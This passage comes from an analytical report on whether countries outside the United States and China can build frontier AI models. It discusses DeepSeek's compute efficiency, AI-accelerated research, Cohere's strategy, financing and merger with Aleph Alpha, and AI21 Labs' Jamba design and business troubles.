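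Microsoft's 60-fold advantage in efficiency is measured against small developers. The same advantage over the leading developers would cover even the upper estimate of the compute gap between Cohere's Command A and the largest training run of its time. But the published coefficients put OpenAI's own advantage over small developers at about tenfold, so Microsoft is only about six times as efficient as OpenAI. That figure is uncertain because few outsiders know how much compute OpenAI used. Mertens and colleagues also count help from stronger "teacher" models as part of a developer's skill. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by OpenAI's models, so some of its efficiency came from OpenAI's compute.

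### DeepSeek as a test case

DeepSeek is the best example of a team getting close to its American rivals with fewer chips. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, and released its V3 model in December 2024. Its reasoning model, R1, followed in January 2025, about four months after the first version of OpenAI's o1.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the final training run at 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At an assumed rent of US$2 per chip-hour, the run cost US$5.576 million. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took eleven times as many chip-hours (30.84 million, on H100s) and performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3 or worse.

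Almost the whole saving came from the model's design. Meta's model uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion but sends each token through only 37 billion of them. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, also about eleven times as much. Both teams therefore got nearly the same number of useful operations from each chip per hour. DeepSeek did so on chips with slower links between them, through careful programming and 8-bit arithmetic for much of the training. It also redesigned the attention mechanism to need less memory, which makes the model cheaper to run.

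This was excellent engineering, but the model still followed the usual relationship between size, data and compute. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to the model's published dimensions and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the actual figure. The elevenfold advantage was also measured against Meta's model. Google had already announced a mixture-of-experts design for Gemini 1.5 early in 2024, so DeepSeek's advantage over the most efficient American laboratories was probably much smaller.

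People often quote US$5.6 million as the cost of building DeepSeek-V3. According to the DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report, that figure covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries. If the final run took the same share of research compute as at Z.ai and MiniMax, the total for research and training was roughly US$25 million to US$45 million.

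The company could also draw on far more than 2,048 chips. High-Flyer had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s by 2021. In January 2025 the consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 newer Nvidia chips, many of them slower versions made for the Chinese market, and that their servers cost about US$1.6 billion. Even allowing for the slower chips, that is more compute than Canada plans for its public supercomputer. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

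Canada, Israel and Switzerland could all carry out DeepSeek-V3's final training run. At full size, the data centre that houses Israel's national supercomputer could repeat it in about two weeks. Switzerland's Apertus took nearly twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and came out nine months later, but it is a much weaker model. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Swiss team restricted itself to data it could publish and covered more than a thousand languages. Still, a shortage of compute for the final run can't explain the difference. DeepSeek had spent years on earlier models and had chips for experiments, and its staff had learned which choices work.

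A group of strong engineers can therefore cut the compute for a final training run by perhaps a factor of ten, provided that it already has thousands of chips for research. The competitive advantage doesn't last. DeepSeek published its methods, and Meta's next generation of models, released in April 2025, also used a mixture-of-experts design. The Chinese company Moonshot built Kimi K2 on an architecture very close to DeepSeek's. Nearly two years after releasing R1, DeepSeek has still not taken the overall lead.

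### Why copying works for followers

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is another way for a follower to save compute. The stronger model's developer has already done the long trial and error of reinforcement learning, so the follower can start from the successful results.

DeepSeek tested how much compute a developer can save by copying a stronger model. It used R1 to produce about 800,000 worked examples and trained smaller open-weight models on them. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model with large-scale reinforcement learning, the model solved only 47%. For a follower, copying took less compute and worked better. But DeepSeek also warned in its R1 paper that going beyond the existing level of ability might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement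 learning.

A distilled model can beat its teacher on some tasks, for instance if its developer combines several teachers or adds training on problems with checkable answers. But to take the overall lead, the developer has to discover methods it can't learn from any available teacher, which is the same search the leaders face, with fewer chips. The teacher's owner can also make copying harder. OpenAI has hidden o1's full chain of reasoning from users since its release, and no outsider can distil a model that its developer keeps in-house.

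Open-weight models save even more compute. A laboratory in Toronto or Singapore can download one, skip pre-training, and spend its whole budget on improving it. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the frontier, so the laboratory could have a model nearly as good as the frontier within weeks. Its staff would learn a lot about post-training but nothing about keeping a very large pre-training run going. If the Chinese developer stopped publishing its weights, the laboratory would have to build the next base model itself or fall behind.

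A short lag is therefore weak evidence that a country could lead. It may reflect original research, access to a good teacher model, or both, and scores alone can't show which. Stronger evidence would be building a model that reaches an important level of ability before any other, or inventing a method that the leaders then adopt. DeepSeek has done the second, but no developer in Canada, Israel, Switzerland or Singapore has done either with a large general-purpose model in recent years.

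### When compute buys research labour

Whitfill and Wu assumed that all research labour was human in the years they studied, which was reasonable up to about 2024. Their theory also covers what comes next:

research labour = human researchers + (algorithm quality × compute for running AI) / compute per AI researcher

Once AI systems can do a researcher's work, a company with spare chips can add labour without hiring anyone. OpenAI is moving in this direction. In July 2026 it said the share of its research compute spent on running AI coding tools internally had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted in Cunningham and colleagues).

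The most detailed evidence on the effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models.

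If labour were useless without a matching increase in experiments, a large increase in AI labour should have made little difference, so Anthropic's acceleration counts against an elasticity near zero. It isn't a clean test, because the company's total spending on compute was rising steeply at the same time, which would also have allowed more experiments. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The company said it made its redactions to avoid helping other AI developers, so followers can evidently no longer count on reading about the leaders' best methods.

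AI systems that do researchers' work could leave a smaller state further behind, even if they increase the amount of research it does. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a national laboratory has 500 researchers and 16,000 H100-equivalents, while a leading company has four times as many researchers (2,000) and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Suppose also that 20 H100-equivalents can run an AI system that does one researcher's work, and that both organisations devote a tenth of their chips to this. The laboratory gains 80 artificial researchers, for a total of 580. The company gains 8,500, for a total of 10,500, or eighteen times as many as the laboratory.

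The outcome is different if AI can do only part of the job. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of interdependent tasks, some of which only humans can do. Making AI cheaper speeds up the tasks it already handles, while making it more capable reduces the share that only humans can do. As long as that share is substantial, skilled people are the scarce input, and each becomes more productive as AI takes over routine work.

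For now, human judgement does seem to be scarce. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's latest tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR rates a task by how long it takes people, and in its original figures the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially in the update, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of them useful. An outstanding scientist in Montreal or Tel Aviv might still have an advantage in choosing a research direction, which also takes judgement. Safe Superintelligence is making roughly this bet.

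A few experts can already do a lot with rented AI. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a biology project in which people directed AI agents for a month for US$7,703. More than half of that, US$4,040, paid for 2,020 hours of chip time, and most of the rest paid for the DeepSeek model that ran the agents. Any good university group could afford this. But the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 alone used about 1,400 times as much chip time, so experiments on large language models remain expensive even when AI labour is cheap. Groups in California can rent the same agents.

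Forecasters disagree about how long human judgement will remain scarce. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that AI will probably be good enough during 2027 for a company to prefer it to the best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) replies that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than such extrapolations imply. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's.

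If Naam is right, talent-rich states have more time to use their researchers, but the leaders still gain more from automation. These leaders also employ excellent scientists, and can give each of them stronger unreleased models and far more chips to run them on. Automated research is therefore likely to help a Canadian or Israeli laboratory reach any fixed level of ability sooner, but also to make it harder to catch a leader that keeps improving.

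## The state-backed company: Cohere in Canada

Since late 2024 the Canadian government has committed up to C$1.84 billion to Cohere, almost as much as Canada's whole original compute strategy. Cohere also has well-known founders, engineers who have trained large models, and paying customers. If Canadian talent and public money can produce a frontier developer, Cohere is the most likely candidate.

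### Models that fit on the customer's own machines

Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019. All three had studied computer science in the city, according to the University of Toronto's *AI company Cohere, founded by U of T alumni*. Gomez co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper with seven others while he was an undergraduate intern at Google. Frosst had worked with Geoffrey Hinton at Google's Toronto laboratory. They therefore understood the transformer well before most of the industry did, but they had learned it on Google's computers, and in 2021 Cohere made a deal to train its own models on Google's chips.

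Cohere at first sold access to its models over the internet, as OpenAI did. It now focuses on organisations that want to run a model on their own machines or in a closed-off part of a rented data centre. This lets a bank use the model on customer records without sending them to an outside company. *Canada joins Nvidia in backing Cohere’s record C$7bn Series E* (Dina, 2026) lists RBC, TD Bank, Bell Canada and Fujitsu among the customers.

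This business limits how large the models can be, because a model's parameters have to fit in the memory of the customer's chips:

memory for the parameters = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

At 8-bit precision each parameter takes one byte, so a billion parameters take a gigabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes.

| Model | Developer's country | Parameters | Memory at 8 bits | H100s needed, at least |
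|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | Canada | 111 billion | 111 GB | 2 |
| Command A+ | Canada | 218 billion | 218 GB | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 671 billion | 671 GB | 9 |
| Kimi K2 | China | about 1 trillion | about 1,000 GB | 13 |

The real numbers are higher, because the chips also need memory for the text they process. Storing each parameter in 4 bits halves the requirement but can make the answers worse. A bank could run Command A on two of the eight chips in a standard server, while DeepSeek-V3 would not fit on all eight.

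Memory also makes the mixture-of-experts design less useful to Cohere than to DeepSeek. Command A+ uses only 25 billion parameters for each token, which saves computation, but all 218 billion have to be in memory because any of them may be used for the next token. A developer that serves millions of users from its own data centre can spread that memory over far more requests than a bank running the model for a few hundred employees.

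Small models are cheap to train. Command A's final training run cost an estimated US$7 million to US$42 million, compared with about US$500 million for Grok 4. This rough estimate uses the likely range for Command A's training compute and assumes that H100 chips ran at 40% of full speed and cost US$1.50 to US$3.00 per hour. Cohere also avoids much of the cost of serving its models because many customers supply their own chips. For comparison, serving took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. However, Cohere sees less of how people use its models as a result, and developers learn a good deal from that information.

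The strategy has a serious weakness, because a bank can also download a Chinese open-weight model and run it just as privately, and the best of these score far above anything Cohere has released. Some customers won't use Chinese models, but they can get the same privacy from open-weight models made by American companies such as Nvidia. Many customers will pay for a supplier that installs the system, connects it to their records and provides support when it breaks, so Cohere has to sell trust and service as much as the model itself.

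### Public money for an American-run data centre

In December 2024, Ottawa announced its first large commitment to Cohere, up to C$240 million towards a C$725 million computing project. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out Nvidia chips, builds and runs the data centre, and Cohere is its customer. The government is paying up to a third of the cost for Cohere to use American-owned machines in Canada.

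Using CoreWeave was probably faster than relying on a new Canadian operator, because CoreWeave already knew how to build and run large clusters. The government can also inspect the site and apply Canadian law there. But American law can require an American company to hand over data it controls, wherever the company stores it, and CoreWeave can offer the chips to someone else when the contract ends. CoreWeave would also count as foreign under the ownership test that Ottawa adopted in 2026 for its computing fund.

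The project is also small by frontier standards. C$725 million is a little over US$500 million, about the estimated cost of Grok 4's final training run alone, so one run of that size would have left Cohere nothing for experiments. The same sum would cover at least a dozen final runs for models like Command A, which is much closer to how the company works.

### The October 2026 financing round

Cohere announced a far larger sum on 29 October 2026. It reported the "initial close" of a Series E round with a target of up to C$7 billion (Cohere, 2026). An initial close means that a first group of investors has signed. Some headlines, such as Telecompaper's *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE*, present the target as money already raised.

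Dina reports that Cohere declined to say how much investors have committed, although its chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg that the first close includes "most of it". Two commitments are known. Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns the Lidl supermarkets, had promised US$600 million earlier and leads the round, and Canada has agreed to invest up to US$1.14 billion. Together they come to about C$2.4 billion, or a little over a third of the target. If Chadwick is right, other investors have committed at least another C$1.1 billion.

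Cohere's fundraising target grew quickly. In September the *Globe and Mail* reported talks about raising US$2 billion to US$3 billion, according to *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (Rieger, 2026). The full round would now be about US$5 billion.

News reports give two valuations, C$35.7 billion and US$20.5 billion, which look inconsistent even after conversion. Bloomberg's US$20.5 billion is the value before the new money. The government's investment appears as both C$1.6 billion and US$1.14 billion, which implies an exchange rate of about C$1.40 to the US dollar. Then:

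US$20.5 billion × 1.40 = C$28.7 billion before the round

C$28.7 billion + C$7 billion = C$35.7 billion after it

Cohere's higher figure therefore assumes that it raises the whole C$7 billion. If it raised C$4 billion at the same price, the company would be worth C$32.7 billion afterwards. The difference is only the cash raised, so US$20.5 billion, which excludes that cash, is the better measure of how investors value the business. It is roughly three times the value a year earlier.

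Cohere has published growth rates more freely than revenue. It says that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions and contracts, grew by more than 165% in the year to the end of September 2026. 中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a short item on a Chinese finance portal, gives the level as US$240 million and dates it only to "this year". That is probably the level around the start of 2026. It can hardly be the September figure, because growth of more than 165% would then imply no more than US$91 million in September 2025, and Reuters had reported US$100 million as early as May 2025.

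If so, and if revenue rose throughout, Cohere's yearly revenue was between US$100 million and US$240 million in September 2025 and between US$265 million and US$636 million in September 2026. That would mean investors value the company at 32 to 77 times its yearly revenue. Even US$636 million would pay for only about six days of Anthropic's compute at its third-quarter rate of spending.

Cohere's claim that its customer count rose twentyfold in a year, to 300, also needs careful reading. It implies that the company had only 15 customers a year earlier. If revenue grew 2.65-fold over the same period, the average customer now pays about 87% less. Either Cohere has signed up many small or trial customers, or it has changed what it counts as a customer.

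### What Canada gets for C$1.6 billion

If the government invests the full C$1.6 billion at the same price as other investors, it will own between 4.5% and 5% of Cohere, depending on the final size of the round. It can't outvote the other shareholders with a stake that small, so its power depends on the conditions of the deal and any special rights attached to its shares.

The conditions listed by the Prime Minister of Canada require Cohere to keep its incorporation and headquarters in Canada. By 2030, it must commit C$1.7 billion (about US$1.2 billion) to computing infrastructure there and create at least 1,000 well-paid technical jobs. It must also invest in research partnerships, make room for students and recent graduates, and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. MobileSyrup's *Cohere pledges to invest $4 billion into R&D, create 1,500 jobs* (2026) gives larger numbers,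 which are probably company targets above the government's minimum.

These sums would make a large difference in Canada but little difference at the frontier. At US$40,000 for each installed H100-equivalent, the infrastructure commitment would buy about 30,000, or 1.7% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Even if Cohere spent the full C$4 billion for research and development (about US$2.9 billion) on compute in one year, it would spend less than OpenAI did on research compute in 2024.

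The government's C$1.6 billion investment is also nearly equal to the C$1.7 billion infrastructure commitment. Ottawa could therefore be paying for most of the data-centre capacity it has asked Cohere to provide, though unlike with a grant, it gets shares in return.

*Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the opposition Conservatives want the government to publish the terms and explain why it had to invest at all. The second demand is harder to answer because Prime Minister Mark Carney calls the investment commercial. If private investors were willing to fund the whole round at this valuation, Cohere didn't need public money, and if they weren't, the government may be paying too much. Ministers can reply that they are buying the headquarters condition, which a private investor would have no reason to ask for. Whether that is a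 good bargain depends on how likely Cohere was to leave and whether the condition still applies after the government has paid its last instalment, neither of which is public.

The staged payments give Ottawa the most leverage in the early years, when Cohere is least likely to want to move. A sale is more likely if Cohere's business disappoints, as Element AI's had before it was sold. A strong Cohere would be too expensive for most buyers, but if it were weak, the government would have to allow a sale, veto it if it has that power, or pay to keep the company going. A promise to keep a headquarters in Toronto also doesn't stop an American company from hiring away the researchers.

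### The merger with Aleph Alpha

Cohere's plans now depend on Germany as well as Canada. On 16 September 2026 it signed an agreement to combine with Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that Germany had once hoped would become its national champion. They had announced the plan in April. Cohere says the merged company will keep the Cohere name, employ more than 1,000 people and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research centre in Heidelberg. Ilhan Scheer, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, will become chief operating officer when the deal closes.

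The merger still needed final regulatory approval when the companies signed, and on 29 October Rieger said it was in its "final steps". The round and the merger are therefore separate transactions, and investors had begun to sign up for the round before the merger was complete.

*Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) gives a figure of US$20 billion. This is most plausibly the value of the combined company rather than the price of Aleph Alpha, since Aleph Alpha had revenue of less than €1 million in 2023. Nearly all of that value must come from Cohere.

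Aleph Alpha's history is a discouraging precedent for national champions that hope to reach the frontier. It was founded in the same year as Cohere, trained its own large language models, and in 2023 announced more than US$500 million of backing from German companies including Schwarz, Bosch and SAP. Within about a year it had stopped competing on models and turned to software that helps organisations use AI. Cohere gains Aleph Alpha's engineers and German government customers, but not a second team close to the frontier.

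Schwarz matters more for compute. Its cloud business, STACKIT, will provide computing power to the merged company, and the group is building a German data centre with room for 100,000 AI chips, according to 中财网. If these were Nvidia B200s, each equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, the full site would have 230,000 H100-equivalents, nearly eight times what Cohere's Canadian infrastructure commitment would buy. Cohere won't get all of them, because Schwarz wants to sell cloud services to other European organisations. Even so, the largest cluster Cohere can use may be in Germany and belong to a German shareholder. Le Monde Informatique's *Cohere lève jusqu'à 7 Md$ canadien pour accélérer dans l'IA souveraine* reports that Schwarz wants to offer Cohere's technology on STACKIT, so it will be a route to customers as well as an investor and supplier.

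Canada's conditions allow a second headquarters in Berlin, because they require a Canadian headquarters but not that it be the only one. A second headquarters does make it less clear who controls the company. If the two governments disagreed about exports, a sale or a training run, Canadian company law would govern the parent, but Germany could regulate the Heidelberg researchers and the STACKIT data centres. The merger announcement, Cohere (2026), advertises "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty", but their value depends on who can enforce them. A government veto over a sale would protect both countries better than a seat on an advisory board.

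### The case against "frontier fatalism"

On the day of the financing announcement, the three founders published an essay, *Who gets to build the frontier for AI*. The essay opposes what they call "frontier fatalism", the view that a few American and Chinese companies are certain to build the most capable models and everyone else will have to rent them.

Gomez had already made much of the political case in June. In Fortune (2026), he argued that democracies should stop renting critical AI from a few foreign providers, because hospitals, banks and armies will come to depend on systems that someone else can switch off. In an essay six days earlier, also in Fortune (2026), he had proposed models from various suppliers that customers can "take full custody of", and offered the Canadian-German alliance as a blueprint. He also complained that governments often treat sovereignty as branding.

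These arguments explain why a country might want its own developer, but they don't show that it can have one at the frontier, which is what the fatalist disputes. The best evidence for the founders' side comes from other companies. DeepSeek came close to its American rivals with far less training compute than Meta. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given level of performance to a third each year, a model that costs US$500 million to train now might cost under US$60 million in two years. A smaller developer that can wait will be able to afford almost any level of performance the leaders have already reached.

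The fatalist's best reply is that the leaders will keep scaling up too. Even if Cohere raised the full US$5 billion and spent it all on chips, its cluster would fall well short of those used for the largest training runs of 2026. Keeping pace could take US$17.5 billion the next year, most of Cohere's current valuation. Falling prices help every developer, and the leaders have far more to spend.

The disagreement is partly about what would disprove fatalism. If companies outside the United States and China only have to build useful models from scratch, then Cohere and its French counterpart, Mistral, have already disproved it. But if a newcomer has to match the best models and keep matching them, nothing in Cohere's record counts against it yet. The first standard is enough for governments that want to protect a hospital from being cut off, while those that worry about falling behind in military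 or scientific AI need a company to be able to meet the second.

### American chips, and shareholders from several countries

Critics of the "sovereign" label can point to foreign involvement at nearly every stage of Cohere's business. Cohere trains on American chips, and an American company, CoreWeave, runs its publicly subsidised cluster. Cohere's investors include Nvidia, Schwarz and Prosperity7 Ventures, a fund that belongs to Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Nvidia also owns shares in CoreWeave and can sell it chips, so some of the money Nvidia invests in Cohere can return to Nvidia through CoreWeave.

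Cohere's *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), a written submission to American senators, promoted the company's independence. It claimed that Cohere differed from its rivals because it had not taken multi-billion-dollar funding from a technology giant. That is still a fair distinction from OpenAI, which relied heavily on Microsoft, and Anthropic, which relied on Amazon and Google. No single foreign technology company is known to have comparable influence over Cohere through ownership, though Cohere could still depend on a single supplier.

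The criticism is weaker from a customer's point of view. A bank that has the model's parameters on its own servers can keep running the model even if CoreWeave cancels Cohere's contract, Washington restricts chip exports, or Cohere goes bankrupt. The bank would lose updates and support, and its chips would eventually wear out. But it would still have much more control than a subscription to an American service gives, so "sovereign" is a reasonable description of what Cohere sells.

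The criticism is much stronger for Canada as a country that wants to develop models. Cohere can't train the next model without new chips and somewhere to run them. It can reduce its dependence on Nvidia by using chips from AMD, another investor in Cohere, but AMD, like Nvidia, is American and relies on TSMC to make its chips.

Cohere has chosen not to design its own chips, unlike Google, Amazon and, more recently, OpenAI. That is probably right for a company of its size. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that a competitive design costs US$500 million and saves US$10,000 per H100-equivalent. Cohere would need to use 50,000 of them to break even, but its Canadian commitment pays for only about 30,000. It would also need engineers to write the chip's software, and would still have to have the chip made in Taiwan. A Canadian chip would reduce one kind of dependence, but Cohere could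 better spend the money on training. A very large developer can spread the design cost over many more chips, so the leaders get cheaper chips as well as more of them.

### Frontier ambition and ordinary office work

Accounts differ on whether Cohere aims to compete at the frontier. The 2023 submission to the Senate called it "a frontier foundational model developer" that competed with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Telecompaper links the 2026 round to an ambition to build frontier models as an alternative to American and Chinese ones, and Carney's office expects "far more advanced models". But according to Digital Journal's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026), Cohere distinguishes itself from OpenAI and Anthropic by building for businesses and governments. Fortune (2026) wrote of the April merger plan that the middle powers' goal was to avoid being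 left out of the AI race, not to win it.

Cohere's spending, which is better evidence of its aims than its slogans, suggests that reaching the frontier is not its priority. Until now it has built models that fit on a few chips, and its best one was at least nine months behind the frontier at launch. It is merging with a company that gave up building frontier models. In October it moved to buy Aisle, a Czech start-up that uses AI for cybersecurity, and the purchase should help it sell to cautious institutions. Its known infrastructure commitments would buy tens of thousands of chips over several years, while a frontier developer needs hundreds of thousands at once. According to Le Monde Informatique, citing Reuters, the new money will go to models, products for regulated industries and computing infrastructure. A developer set on reaching the frontier would have to put nearly all of it into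 compute and research.

Cohere therefore mainly serves customers who don't need the most capable model, while trying to improve its models enough to keep those customers. This is a sensible business, but its customers' needs may grow. As AI agents take on longer and less routine work, a bank may find that a stronger model finishes jobs that Cohere's private one can't, and decide the extra ability is worth some loss of control.

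If Cohere turned to building frontier models, the change would be visible. It would have to reserve about 100,000 linked chips for a single training run and release models too large for most customers to install. It would also need investors to put in several times as much money the following year, before the first model had earned back its cost. The October round could pay to begin reserving the chips. Cohere's present course still has some value for Canada, because it keeps engineers in the country who have trained large models from scratch. They would be the obvious people to lead a frontier project if the government ever decided to pay for one.

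## Privately funded laboratories in Israel: AI21 Labs and Safe Superintelligence

Canada put public money into Cohere, while Israel left its language-model developers to find private investors. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, raised US$336 million, released several generations of models and stopped selling them in May 2026. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), an American company with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, has raised about US$8 billion and released nothing. Both recruited from Israel's small community of AI researchers, so a difference in local talent can't explain why investors gave SSI more than twenty times as much as AI21.

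### AI21's early start

Amnon Shashua, Yoav Shoham and Ori Goshen founded AI21 in 2017. Shashua had co-founded Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems that Intel bought for about US$15 billion, and Shoham had led Stanford University's AI laboratory. The company's first well-known product was Wordtune, an assistant that rewrites and corrects users' text. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, AI21 released Jurassic-1, a language model trained with roughly as much compute as GPT-3.

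AI21's finances peaked in November 2023. Intel Capital's *AI21 Completes $208 Million Oversubscribed Series C Round* (2023) gives the company's valuation as US$1.4 billion and the total raised since its founding as US$336 million. Google and Nvidia had invested earlier in the same round.

AI21 was already moving away from general-purpose models, the approach that produced the frontier models, before it ran short of money. In the same announcement, it argued that business customers were paying for abilities they didn't need, and it offered smaller models for particular jobs, such as summarising text or answering questions from a customer's own documents. OpenAI and Anthropic were betting that one general model would eventually do all of these jobs better.

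### How Jamba saves memory

AI21's most original technical work was Jamba, a language model design that needs much less memory than an ordinary transformer to process long texts. The company described it in *Jamba* (2024) and released the weights of the first version.

In a transformer, each attention layer calculates two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the model compares its current position with the keys of all the earlier tokens and uses the results to decide how much weight each value gets. The chip keeps the keys and values in a cache so that it doesn't have to calculate them again at every step. The cache grows with the length of the text:

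cache size = 2 × attention layers × numbers per key × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because the chip stores both a key and a value. Mixtral, a French model of about the same size as Jamba, has 32 attention layers, with 1,024 numbers per key at two bytes each. For a text of 256,000 tokens, about as long as several novels, the cache would take:

2 × 32 × 1,024 × 2 × 256,000 ≈ 34 billion bytes, or 34 gigabytes

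A state-space layer replaces this growing cache with a summary of fixed size, called the state. The layer updates the state as it reads each token and then calculates its output from it:

new state = A × old state + B × input

output = C × new state

Jamba uses a type of state-space layer called Mamba, which the American researchers Albert Gu and Tri Dao had published less than four months before Jamba's release. In a state-space layer, A controls how much of the old state survives, B how much of the new token enters it, and C what the layer outputs. In Mamba, the current token affects all three settings, so the layer can learn to keep a name and discard filler words. The state takes the same amount of memory after 256,000 tokens as after 100.

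A Mamba layer keeps a running summary of the text it has read, and that summary loses detail. If a contract gives an account number on its third page, the summary may no longer contain the exact digits a hundred pages later, whereas an attention layer can still look them up. In AI21's tests, a model with only Mamba layers often failed to follow the format of the examples in its prompt.

Jamba therefore combines the two types, with one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Only 4 of its 32 layers need a cache, so the cache is an eighth the size of Mixtral's, or a little over 4 gigabytes. The states of the other 28 layers add about 7 megabytes. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025), a study that used a version of Jamba, gives nearly the same figures, 4 gigabytes for Jamba and 32 for comparable models.

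Jamba is also a mixture-of-experts model, with 52 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. At 8-bit precision, the parameters take up 52 of the 80 gigabytes on an H100. That leaves 28 gigabytes, enough for Jamba's cache but not for a 34-gigabyte one. AI21 put the practical limit on a single chip at about 140,000 tokens, probably because intermediate results also need space. The larger model described in *Jamba-1.5* (2024) has 94 billion active parameters and runs on eight such chips.

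These savings make AI21's models cheaper to use, especially when a customer runs them on long documents. They do little to reduce the compute needed for pre-training, so Jamba didn't give the company a cheap way to reach the frontier.

Other developers have since built similar hybrids. *SketchSSM* (2026), a paper on state-space models, cites Jamba along with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a 2026 model that also mixes Mamba and attention layers. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several more, including Samba, Zamba and Falcon-H1. AI21 deserves only part of the credit, because it combined existing ideas and Google published a related hybrid, Griffin, a few weeks before Jamba. But Jamba showed early on that the combination works in a large commercial model, and it is probably the closest any Israeli developer has come to changing how others build language models.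 AI21 earned little from this influence, because competitors could read the paper and customers could download the weights.

### The funding round that never closed

In May 2025, news outlets reported that Google and Nvidia were backing a new US$300 million funding round for AI21 Labs. SiliconANGLE's *AI21 Labs raises $300M from Google and Nvidia* (2025) described the money as already raised. The Israeli business newspaper Calcalist's *AI21 Labs raising $300 million Series D to build reliable AI* reported more cautiously that the round "would bring" the company's total funding to US$636 million.

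AI21 never completed the reported US$300 million round. Calcalist's *AI21 never closed its reported $300 million round* established in January 2026 that the company had raised nothing since November 2023. By then, funding totals that included the round had spread. In December 2025, *After raising $700m, AI21 Labs looks for exit*, in Globes, another Israeli business newspaper, put the total at almost US$700 million, apparently by counting the unfinished round and rounding up. Two weeks later, Globes' *AI21 Labs denies Nvidia acquisition talks* gave the company's own figure of no more than US$336 million.

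### Two failed sales

At the end of 2025, Calcalist reported that Nvidia was in advanced talks to buy AI21 for US$2 billion to US$3 billion (*Nvidia in advanced talks to acquire AI21 in $2-3 billion deal*). Nvidia reportedly wanted mainly AI21's roughly 200 employees, which implied a price of US$10 million to US$15 million each.

On 12 January 2026, AI21 denied having discussed an acquisition with Nvidia. Days earlier, Shashua had told Bloomberg that there were talks with Nvidia and others, but none close to a deal, and Goshen had written much the same to employees. Globes pointed out that the denial covered only an "acquisition". Large technology companies often hire a start-up's staff and license its technology instead of buying it, which avoids a long review by regulators. The denial and Shashua's remarks could both have been accurate.

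Nvidia did not buy AI21, though some websites still say it did. In April, Calcalist's *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 after Nvidia deal falls through* reported that AI21 was in talks with Nebius, the cloud company behind Israel's national supercomputer. As of late November 2026, *AI21 Labs*, Calcalist's running list of its stories on the company, showed no completed purchase.

The Nebius sale failed too. On 18 May, AI21 told employees it would cut its workforce from about 180 to 70, and most of the layoffs were in Israel, according to Ynet's *Amnon Shashua’s AI firm cuts over 60% of staff*. The company stopped selling standalone models and kept Maestro, which chooses the models and tools an AI agent uses for a task. Globes' *Shashua’s AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees* reported that the remaining staff would keep improving the algorithms of its language models, while Calcalist reported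 that AI21 was halting development of the Jamba family.

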